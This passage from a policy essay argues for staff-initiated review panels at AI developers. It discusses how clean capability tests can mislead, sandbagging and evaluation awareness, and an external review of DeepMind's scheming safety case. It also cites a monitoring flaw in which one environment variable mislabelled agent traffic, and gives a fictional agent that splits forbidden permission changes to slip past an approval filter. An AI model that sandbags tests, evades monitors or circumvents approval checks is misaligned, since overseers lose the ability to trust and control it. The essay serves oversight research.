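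In the simplest case, management knows about the capability and is withholding the evidence. For example, an engineer may once have got the AI model to break into a system, and somebody left the result out of the documentation. This is like the General Motors dispute, and a panel that could demand the logs and question the engineer would have a good chance of finding out.

Another possibility is that nobody knows the capability exists. The testers may have worked honestly but given the model poor tools or stopped too soon, so the capability has never appeared. Management could hand over every file and answer every question truthfully, and the panel would still not find it. Similarly, accurate accounts from Truitt would not have revealed oil that nobody knew was under the factory.

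The AI model may instead recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and so perform worse than it can. Researchers call this sandbagging. Opening the files could then make things worse, because they contain plenty of misleading results.

Forced disclosure solves only the problem of withheld information. It may even weaken the staff's position when nothing has been withheld. If they accuse management of hiding something and the panel searches the files and finds nothing, management will look vindicated, even though the search could not have found a capability that no test had brought out.

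### What a clean result is worth

Staff could win the argument by showing the panel a single genuine break-in, while management can only show it more failed attempts. Those can't rule out the capability, because there will always be prompts and tools that nobody has tried.

Failures to detect the ability are still evidence, and a calculation shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a panel initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. The company runs a test that would detect the ability 60% of the time if it were there and never gives a false alarm. The test finds nothing.

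Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of these, 200 have the ability, and the test catches 120 of them and misses 80. The 800 models that lack the ability all get a clean result too. That makes 880 clean results, and in 80 of them, or about 9%, the model has the ability anyway. In general:

chance the ability is there after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d is the test's detection rate. If p is 20% and the test catches the ability only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 17%, so the panel has learned very little.

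| Chance before the test | After a clean result, 20% detection | After a clean result, 60% detection | After a clean result, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 5% |

Two sides can therefore accept the same negative test result, calculate correctly from it, and remain far apart. Managers who start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability, and who believe the test catches it 60% of the time, will end up at 2%. Staff who start at 50% and believe the test catches it 20% of the time will end up at 44%. Closing a gap like this takes an excellent test. Even someone who starts at 20% would have to believe the test catches the ability about 96% of the time to end up at 1%.

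Running more tests helps if they have different weaknesses. Two independent tests that each catch the ability 60% of the time would both miss it only 16% of the time, so two clean results would reduce the chance that the model has it from 20% to about 4%. But if both tests gave the model the same inadequate tools, the second would probably miss whatever the first missed, and the chance would stay close to the 9% left after one clean result.

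The dispute is then about the detection rate. Testers can estimate it by running the test on models known to have the ability and counting how often it shows up. This is worth doing, although a test that works on last year's model may not work on this year's. Testers can also check whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If extra effort was barely raising scores, they might reasonably conclude that the model was close to its limit, but that conclusion would have been badly wrong for one of OpenAI's recent models.

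### One model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the organisation ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how GPT-6 Astra did under two set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
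|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

The model could get almost everything right, but a tester who had only the standard set-up could reasonably have concluded that it was levelling off somewhere in the sixties, because its score rose by 16 points from medium to high effort, by about 5 at the next step and by about 3 at the last. The model did much better with no reasoning effort in the adapted set-up than with maximum effort in the standard one, so testing at maximum effort did not give the "upper bound" that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 associated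 with such tests.

The gap remained in the next version. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2 at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

OpenAI had come across the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level. Once OpenAI changed the two settings, its model solved all six levels. Until then, the ability to finish that game had been a hidden capability in the strict sense, and it could stay hidden without OpenAI or ARC Prize keeping any document secret.

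OpenAI looked for the problem because the low score was embarrassing. The model had solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI didn't understand why it was so poor at puzzle games. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities helps a developer that wants to release a model, so its managers have less reason to look for a problem. Dissenting staff could be useful here because they have a motive to question a score that suits everyone else.

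The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a test set-up can hide a large part of a model's ability even when the testers are competent and have nothing to conceal. They don't show that tests for dangerous abilities are off by as much, because ARC Prize deliberately uses a minimal set-up to compare models from different companies, while a developer testing for danger can use the best tools it has.

### When the model recognises the test

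Better tools would not solve the problem if the AI model were holding back because it recognised the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has an ability, and the test detects that ability 60% of the time in models that don't recognise the test. If this model recognises the test and holds back in two cases out of three, the detection rate falls to 20%, and the chance that it has the ability despite a clean result rises from 9% to 17%. Repeating the test may not help much either, since the model will probably recognise it again for the same reason.

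Many tests are easy to recognise, and a model that recognises one may still do its best, so recognition alone is not a sign of a hidden capability. The panel would need to know whether recognition changed the result, which is much harder to establish than recognition itself.

A recent OpenAI test illustrates the difficulty. The company built it after the attack on Hugging Face to check whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

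The 48% shows that the test can catch this behaviour in at least one model. The 0% is harder to interpret, because we would expect it whether the new model behaves better, as OpenAI intended, or is better at recognising the test.

Even if a model doesn't realise it is being tested, a test that finds no misbehaviour doesn't show that the model never misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 runs. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the July incident, and at a rate of 3%, around 36 of them would have misbehaved.

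A panel could compare the model's behaviour in tests with the logs of its ordinary work to find behaviour that the tests missed. This is more useful for habits, such as cheating on hard tasks, than for rare abilities that no user has yet asked for. The panel could also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. But some of the insiders who spoke to Mills described models that hid their reasoning entirely, and in those cases finding no such mention proves little.

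### What reviewers made of DeepMind's safety case

A panel would have to judge arguments like the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

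*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification before they started and comments on a draft near the end.

DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in) and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of one or the other.

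The reviewers thought the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tests. They found only weak support for the more important claim that the model lacks these abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or made clear whether the system it was vouching for included the tools and accumulated context that the model might have in use. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the reviewers argued that testing a model's behaviour from the outside could never be enough by itself for such a high-stakes decision.

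Testing for situational awareness has an extra difficulty, because a model that understood its circumstances well enough could recognise the test and fail it on purpose. A low score could therefore mean that the model has very little awareness or a great deal. Nothing in the review suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on purpose, but a low score can't rule it out.

Barrett and colleagues also tried a version of the probability calculation. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They left the numbers out of their main text because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this found it a valuable discipline but said the outputs "were not directly useful". A panel should probably expect the same. The calculation can show the two sides where they disagree, but it can't supply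 a detection rate that nobody has measured.

The reviewers challenged the first step of the argument with two examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause this damage without any stealth.

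CrowdStrike is a good example, since the reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. Knight Capital is weaker, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as their financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that one bad change can do enormous damage, but not how easily deliberate sabotage by a model would get past people looking for it.

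DeepMind could fairly answer that the reviewers held its safety case to too high a standard. They assessed it as support for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the current state of the field.

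### Findings that go out of date

A finding about an AI model may go out of date sooner than one about a school district's finances, which should stay roughly true until the next budget. The AI finding depends on a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and the developer may change any of them within weeks. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for example, it also updated the software its coding agent uses to operate a computer.

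Some models can also make their own tools. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in another set-up that let it write and execute code, the model built a different set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and track the patrols. Even if a panel records which tools the testers supplied, it can't list the ones a model might later write.

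Developers release new models in less time than most panels take to report. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 under 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 under 2 September. In those 55 days, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The NRC took far longer than that to decide on Michael Peck's dissent.

Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind's safety case had no expiry date. They also pointed out that DeepMind is working to create some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, because customers want them. For example, a model that understands its circumstances better is a more useful assistant, and a company is more likely to advertise that improvement than to prevent it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what behaviour would show that it no longer held. A panel could easily add the same kind of statement to its findings.

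GovAI concludes that because AI is progressing quickly, outside assessment should be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. This is a strong argument for embedded assessors over panels, since a panel disbands after hearing one dispute. Its report might be outdated and misleading by the time anyone relies on it.

### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

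A labour panel gets much of its influence from publishing its report, but some findings about AI models could do serious harm if criminals or hostile governments read them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, though they said the public faced no immediate threat.

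Suppose staff had told a panel a few months earlier that one of these models could find such weaknesses, and management had denied it. If the panel had discovered that staff were right, it could not have published the proof.

Truman's compromise of 1945 would help a little. He wanted the board to see General Motors' accounts but publish only its findings. Outsiders can evidently vouch for a finding that the public is not allowed to see, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a briefing from the US, that the discovery was new and valid.

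But the compromise works better for financial accounts than for dangerous abilities. A rival could do little with the bare statement that General Motors could afford 19½ cents, but the statement that a model had found a weakness in a particular algorithm would tell an attacker where to look. A panel might therefore have to keep its conclusion secret as well as its evidence.

Secrecy would also make the panel's other reports harder to interpret. If it published every reassuring finding and withheld every alarming one, people would soon learn that a withheld report meant bad news. The panel could avoid this only by sometimes withholding reassuring findings too, but then staff and management would lose the public answer it was meant to give them.

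A secret report could still go to somebody with the power to act on it. GovAI recommends that assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body and, if all else fails, to a government body. The finding would still be useful, but management would no longer face public pressure to explain itself. The panel's influence would then depend on directors or officials whose response the public might never learn about.

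### What a panel could still establish

Someone who favours panels could accept all of this and reply that a panel doesn't have to settle what a model can do to be useful. It may be unable to do that, but it can find out what the company tested, how hard the testers tried, and whether the safety claim follows from the results. These are questions about past events and documents, which panels handle well.

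In the hacking example, the panel might find that the testers had used an old set of tools, that nobody had tried the newer ones, and that the final summary said the model "cannot" break into a defended network when the results showed only that it had not. The panel would still not know whether the model could break in, but the directors would learn that the company's evidence was weaker than its summary suggested, and they could order another test before deciding anything.

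The argument over ARC-AGI-3 suggests that findings of this kind can be enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize defended its approach as the fairest way to compare companies. One disputed point was whether ARC Prize had tested the model through an older interface that lacked certain features, a factual question that a panel could have answered. ARC Prize later decided to publish results from both set-ups, clearly labelled, so the two organisations did not have to agree on which score represented the model's real ability.

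Barrett and colleagues showed that outsiders can also check whether a safety claim follows from its evidence without running the model. Their review took about four months of one person's time. They thought that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early, because of problems they noticed almost immediately, and asked for the missing information. A panel would have that contact because management would be present.

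A panel could also make the dispute more precise. Before another test was run, it could ask each side how likely the test was to catch the ability and what result would change their minds. If management put the chance at 60% and staff put it at 20%, the panel could ask both for their reasons and then recommend a test that both thought more likely to catch it. If no result would change one side's mind, the panel could report that too.

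All of this is useful, but it won't always settle whether to keep the system running. When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome may depend on which side bears the burden of proof. The panel would also have to word its findings carefully. A statement that the panel "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability would be true whether the model lacked the ability or nobody had tested it properly, and a company could quote it in either case.

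The government scientists who investigated the pulp and paper mill also had clean samples, but they already knew that workers were ill. A panel that investigates a hidden capability before anyone has used it will have clean test results and no known harm to suggest that the tests missed something.

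## What terms would a panel at an AI developer need?

A clean test result can mean very little, so whoever writes a panel's rules has to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The closest model for these rules is GovAI's paper on embedded assessments, which covers seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish and where they take serious concerns.

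GovAI's evaluators treat staff as sources of information. On a panel, dissenting staff would be a party to the case, so the rules must also settle two points that GovAI's seven questions don't cover: who has to prove what, and whether the disputed system stays in use during the hearing.

### Who may start a case

A developer could let any employee start a case or require several to sign the complaint. A high threshold would spare managers some trivial cases, but it could stop most of the serious ones. Suppose 20 people know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of signing. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will sign, a 32% chance that at least three will, and a 4% chance that at least five will. In practice colleagues influence each other, but the threshold would still matter a great deal.

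A complaint probably needs only one signature if somebody screens it first. The panel's chair could take two days to check that it concerns a deployed system, identifies a safety claim and gives a specific reason to doubt that claim. A complaint that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy would have passed this check, while the testers' impression that GPT-4o felt slightly off would have been too vague.

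Anyone who signs a complaint risks retaliation. An outside secretary could confirm that the complainant works for the company and keep the name from management, while a representative presents the case. Anonymity won't help much on a team of four, so the agreement should also require the company to justify any dismissal or demotion of a complainant or witness over the following year. GovAI recommends protecting individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer or by their own organisation, but a panel's witnesses would need protection more because they have to go on working at the company.

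GovAI also warns that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Private testimony would help, but management wouldn't be able to respond to it. A reasonable compromise would let the panel use private testimony to decide which records to request, and base its findings on those records.

### Who picks the members and the question

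Staff and management could each name one member and choose the chair by striking names from a list, as in many labour disputes. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would require developers to hire evaluators. The Decoder reports that the proposal includes a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor. A panel wouldn't need a rating agency, because the staff could strike a lenient candidate themselves. But each side might also strike the best-informed candidates and leave a chair who knows little about AI.

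Few people are qualified to serve on a panel, though the work might not require many. If six developers each had four cases a year, and each case occupied three members for three weeks, the panels would need 216 person-weeks a year, or about five people working full time. It would be harder to find experts whom both sides trust and who can start within days. METR, for example, already has staff inside Anthropic, who could hardly judge a complaint about a test they had reviewed.

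GovAI considers it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to an AI developer. It prefers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, such as the one-year ban on certain senior American bank examiners taking paid work at banks they supervised. The terms could also relax the technical requirement for the chair, so that an experienced judge or arbitrator could run the hearing while the other two members assess the tests.

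Staff should write the question, and management should be able to add its own. Neither should be able to delete the other's, since OpenAI's power to refuse questions kept the company's response to early warnings out of the August investigation. The chair could split a question that mixes facts with forecasts, and should make sure each question specifies the model version and its tools.

Staff could still ask the wrong question. If the panel came across something serious that nobody had asked about, it should be able to tell the board without making a finding on it.

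### What the panel may see

GovAI recommends giving evaluators the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for more, the company should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

One of GovAI's examples shows why documents are not enough. While testing Anthropic's monitoring, METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, could mislabel an internal AI agent's traffic, making the monitoring system much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An embedded evaluator has to acquire this knowledge, whereas a panel would often get it from the engineer who brought the case.

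The engineer may not have access to the records management relies on. The panel should show her those records, or at least explain what they contain, so that she can respond. The company should also have to preserve the disputed model and its logs from the day of the complaint. Otherwise it could retire the model before anyone retests it.

All this access increases the risk of leaks. GovAI suggests company-managed laptops, supervised rooms and limits on what evaluators can take away. American patent cases offer a useful precedent because the parties are often competitors. One side's experts read the other's source code on secured computers at a lawyer's office, which logs each inspection and lets no copies out. A panel could work much the same way, except that it should draft its findings on computers that management can't access.

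Management may worry more about lawsuits than about leaks. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a panel's report on an unsafe AI system could be just as useful to someone suing the developer. The agreement could require the panel to warn the company of any demand for its report and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. GovAI thinks developers largely have to accept this risk, because a review that can't uncover anything embarrassing provides little assurance.

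### Who has to prove what

Staff should first have to give a specific reason to doubt a safety claim. Management should then have to support the claim, since it made the claim and holds most of the evidence. This would be fairer than requiring staff to prove that a system is dangerous or management to prove that it is safe, because whichever side had to prove its case would lose most disputes over hidden capabilities.

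Management could rightly object that nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, but how much it has to prove depends on what it chose to say. It can easily support a statement that an agent stayed within its permissions in 400 test runs, but would struggle to show that the agent "cannot" exceed them.

Companies might respond by making their claims so modest that they have no bearing on safety. The panel should therefore ask which claim management relied on in deciding to deploy the system. If management relied only on the claim that 400 runs went well, the panel can say whether that was enough to justify deployment.

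The panel also needs a third verdict, "not established", besides "supported" and "contradicted". This would make it harder for management to present a lack of evidence as good news. In a case GovAI describes, Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, yet the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A panel that had seen only the automated tests should have found the model's safety "not established".

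### Whether the system stays in use

During a review, the panel's chair could recommend a temporary limit on the disputed function, and management would have a day to accept it or give reasons for refusing. Automatic suspension would let a single employee shut down a product by filing a complaint, while leaving the system unchanged could expose the public to the danger in dispute.

The chair can weigh the costs roughly as follows:

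limit the system if q × L > C

A temporary limit on an AI system is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents an accident during the review, multiplied by the damage the accident would do, exceeds the cost of the limit. If restricting an agent for three weeks would cost $2 million and an accident would do $200 million of damage, the limit is worthwhile when that chance is above 1%. The two sides will disagree about the chance, and a neutral person should make the recommendation because the company pays the full cost of the limit while outsiders may suffer most of the damage from an accident.

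The review also has to finish before the next model makes it irrelevant. Three weeks might be long enough for a narrow question and short enough for the answer to be useful. Anthropic recently accepted a longer delay, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company has postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its defences against misuse.

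Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. A three-week panel on such a model would report a week too late, but it would fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for this wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models.

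### Who may redact, and what management owes in reply

GovAI would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A panel should also let the staff comment on redactions, since they may know that the whole case depends on a figure that looks minor. The chair should settle any disagreement.

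GovAI discusses, as one option, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel. Management would use it mainly in the cases it lost, and announcing a review without its findings could even reassure people. GovAI recommends that developers not be able to block the findings.

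It also proposes that the developer publish a response with the recommendations it will adopt, a timetable, and its reasons for declining the rest. A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would be accountable for this before any concern went to the board.

A panel's rules should also require management to answer the findings separately from the recommendations. A company may accept that its test was inadequate and still refuse to withdraw the product, and readers should be able to see both answers. Staff should get the same space to reply. Anyone at the company who quotes a favourable finding should also have to state what the panel did not test.

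### An illustration: the agent and the approval step

The following dispute is fictional. A developer sells an AI agent that maintains customers' computer systems. The agent may edit code and restart servers, but a person has to approve any change to who can access the data. The developer states in its documentation that the agent "cannot" change access permissions without approval, and cites 400 test runs in which it never did.

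On Monday 1 February 2027 an engineer files a complaint. In December's logs she has found two occasions when the agent seemed to split a forbidden change into small steps that the approval filter didn't recognise. Management replies that it repaired the filter on 20 January.

The chair accepts the case on 3 February and tells the company to preserve both versions of the filter, the model and the logs. The next day she recommends that a second person approve every permission change while the panel works. On 5 February management agrees to this for new customers but refuses for existing ones, because it would delay urgent repairs.

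By 8 February the panel has three members and two questions to answer. The engineer asks whether the 400 runs support the word "cannot", and management asks whether the January repair worked.

Over the following week the panel learns that the 400 runs left out a scripting tool that customers have had since December, so it has the company run the agent with that tool, 300 times with the old filter and 300 times with the new one. The panel includes the old filter to check that the test can detect the problem.

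At a closed hearing on 16 February, the head of testing shows that one of the two incidents in the logs was harmless because a customer had approved the change by another route. The engineer accepts this but points out that every test run lasted less than two hours, while some customers leave the agent working overnight.

Both sides receive a draft on 19 February. Management asks the panel to remove the exact steps the agent used, which an attacker could copy, and the number of failures with the old filter. The chair agrees to the first request and refuses the second. On 23 February the panel publishes its report, which includes this finding:

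> *Illustrative finding.* The evidence does not establish that the agent "cannot" change permissions without approval. With the scripting tool, the agent did so in 9 of 300 test runs with the old filter and in none of 300 with the new one. The company's 400 earlier runs did not include this tool. Nobody tested tasks longer than two hours, tools that customers have added themselves, or several agents working together, and we do not know whether the agent recognised the tests. We have high confidence that the new filter made the problem much rarer in short tasks, and moderate confidence that the rate in such tasks is now below 1%. We have no basis for an estimate in longer tasks. This finding lapses on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, its tools or the filter.

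The 1% figure is based on the probability of 300 clean runs in a row, which would be only about 5% if the agent still got round the filter in 1% of runs. The panel's confidence is moderate rather than high because the agent may have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual.

A much lower rate could still matter. If the agent got round the filter once in 1,000 runs, the panel would have had a 74% chance of seeing no failures. Customers who gave the agent 2,000 such tasks a day would suffer about two unauthorised changes in that time.

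The panel recommends a second approval for all overnight tasks until the company has tested them. Management publishes its response on 2 March, 29 days after the complaint. It accepts the finding, replaces "cannot" with the test results and promises to test longer tasks by 31 March. It adopts the second approval for customers who hold medical or financial records but declines it for everyone else, saying that the extra approval would make the overnight service unusable. The engineer replies that other customers also have data worth protecting.

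Nobody has learned whether the agent can get round the new filter. But the company has stopped making a claim it couldn't support, and customers can decide for themselves whether to leave the agent running overnight. Management also benefited, because the panel confirmed that its repair had helped.

### The case for binding power

A real company could hand over its records and give a serious answer, as the fictional one did, but then abolish the panel after its first embarrassing report. GovAI points out that developers who decide whether and when to host a review may host one mostly when they expect good news. A voluntary scheme could also expose well-meaning companies to bad publicity and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse to take part.

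Amodei makes a similar argument in his November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Some critics would apply this to Amodei as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that the company calling for a slowdown was also winning the race.

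The strongest argument for binding power is that a safety dispute can affect people who are absent from the hearing. In a pay dispute, the two sides can settle on almost anything because the consequences fall mainly on them. Staff and management at an AI developer, however, could agree to run a risk that falls mostly on people who have never heard of the system. An advisory panel would inform those people but give them no way to refuse the risk.

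Binding arbitration would be the quickest way to make decisions enforceable, since it needs only a contract. An arbitrator could order the company to switch off an agent or withdraw a claim. But the order would bind only companies that had signed, and the arbitrator, like the company, would not be accountable to voters. The arbitrator would also have to decide cases that the evidence can't settle. In the fictional dispute, a final-offer arbitrator would have had to choose between keeping the agent as it was and withdrawing it, though the evidence justified neither.

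A regulator could cover every company and act for the public. Government inspectors already have this kind of power in some American industries. GovAI notes that slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

Amodei's outline for AI legislation doesn't go that far, but it would give the government real control. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training or internally deploying a frontier model, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The law would limit how soon a much stronger model could help build its successors, and would moderate the industry's pace of progress.

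The government could block public releases and internal use if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." A two-sided hearing could be part of that process, but none of the five principles, as Stanton reports them, would let employees start one.

Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises Anthropic for doing too little about safety, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Liability matters for panels too, because if a favourable report protected a company from lawsuits, management would have a strong reason to seek one on the narrowest possible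 question.

### The case for starting with voluntary findings

Legislation may take years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

The prospects have improved somewhat since then. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation that passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the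 University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

Even a law that passed quickly would need institutions to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a framework proposed by OpenAI and found that it covered overriding state laws in much more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess them. It concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built". Voluntary panels could start building some of it now, by training neutrals and finding out which kinds of question they can answer.

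Companies may also accept findings more readily when the findings can't lead to an order. An engineer's admission of a mistake might lead to a better test if made to an advisory panel, but could take the product off the market if made to a regulator. GovAI reports that Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring of AI agents less than 24 hours after METR identified it, though nothing in METR's report suggests that Anthropic was required to fix it.

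This is weak evidence for the general claim, because the repair was probably easy and Anthropic had invited METR to look for such flaws. The Long Island Rail Road's owner rejected two advisory reports that would have cost it money. A company is likely to accept a voluntary finding when it didn't know about the problem and wants to fix it, but much less likely to when it already knows and has decided that the risk is worth taking.

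A developer could avoid part of this choice by making the procedure binding and the outcome advisory. It could sign a two-year contract with its staff that guarantees access to evidence, the deadlines, publication and a written response. It could also pay the panel's budget into a separate account in advance. If management withheld a log or missed a deadline, the staff could take the complaint to binding arbitration, because an arbitrator can judge far more reliably whether a company handed over a log than whether its model is safe.

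The contract would still let management decide whether to deploy. That is tolerable when the worst outcome is a corrupted customer database, but much harder to defend when the system might help someone build a biological weapon. For risks of that kind, the panel should send its full findings to a government body with the power to stop the system, as soon as such a body exists.
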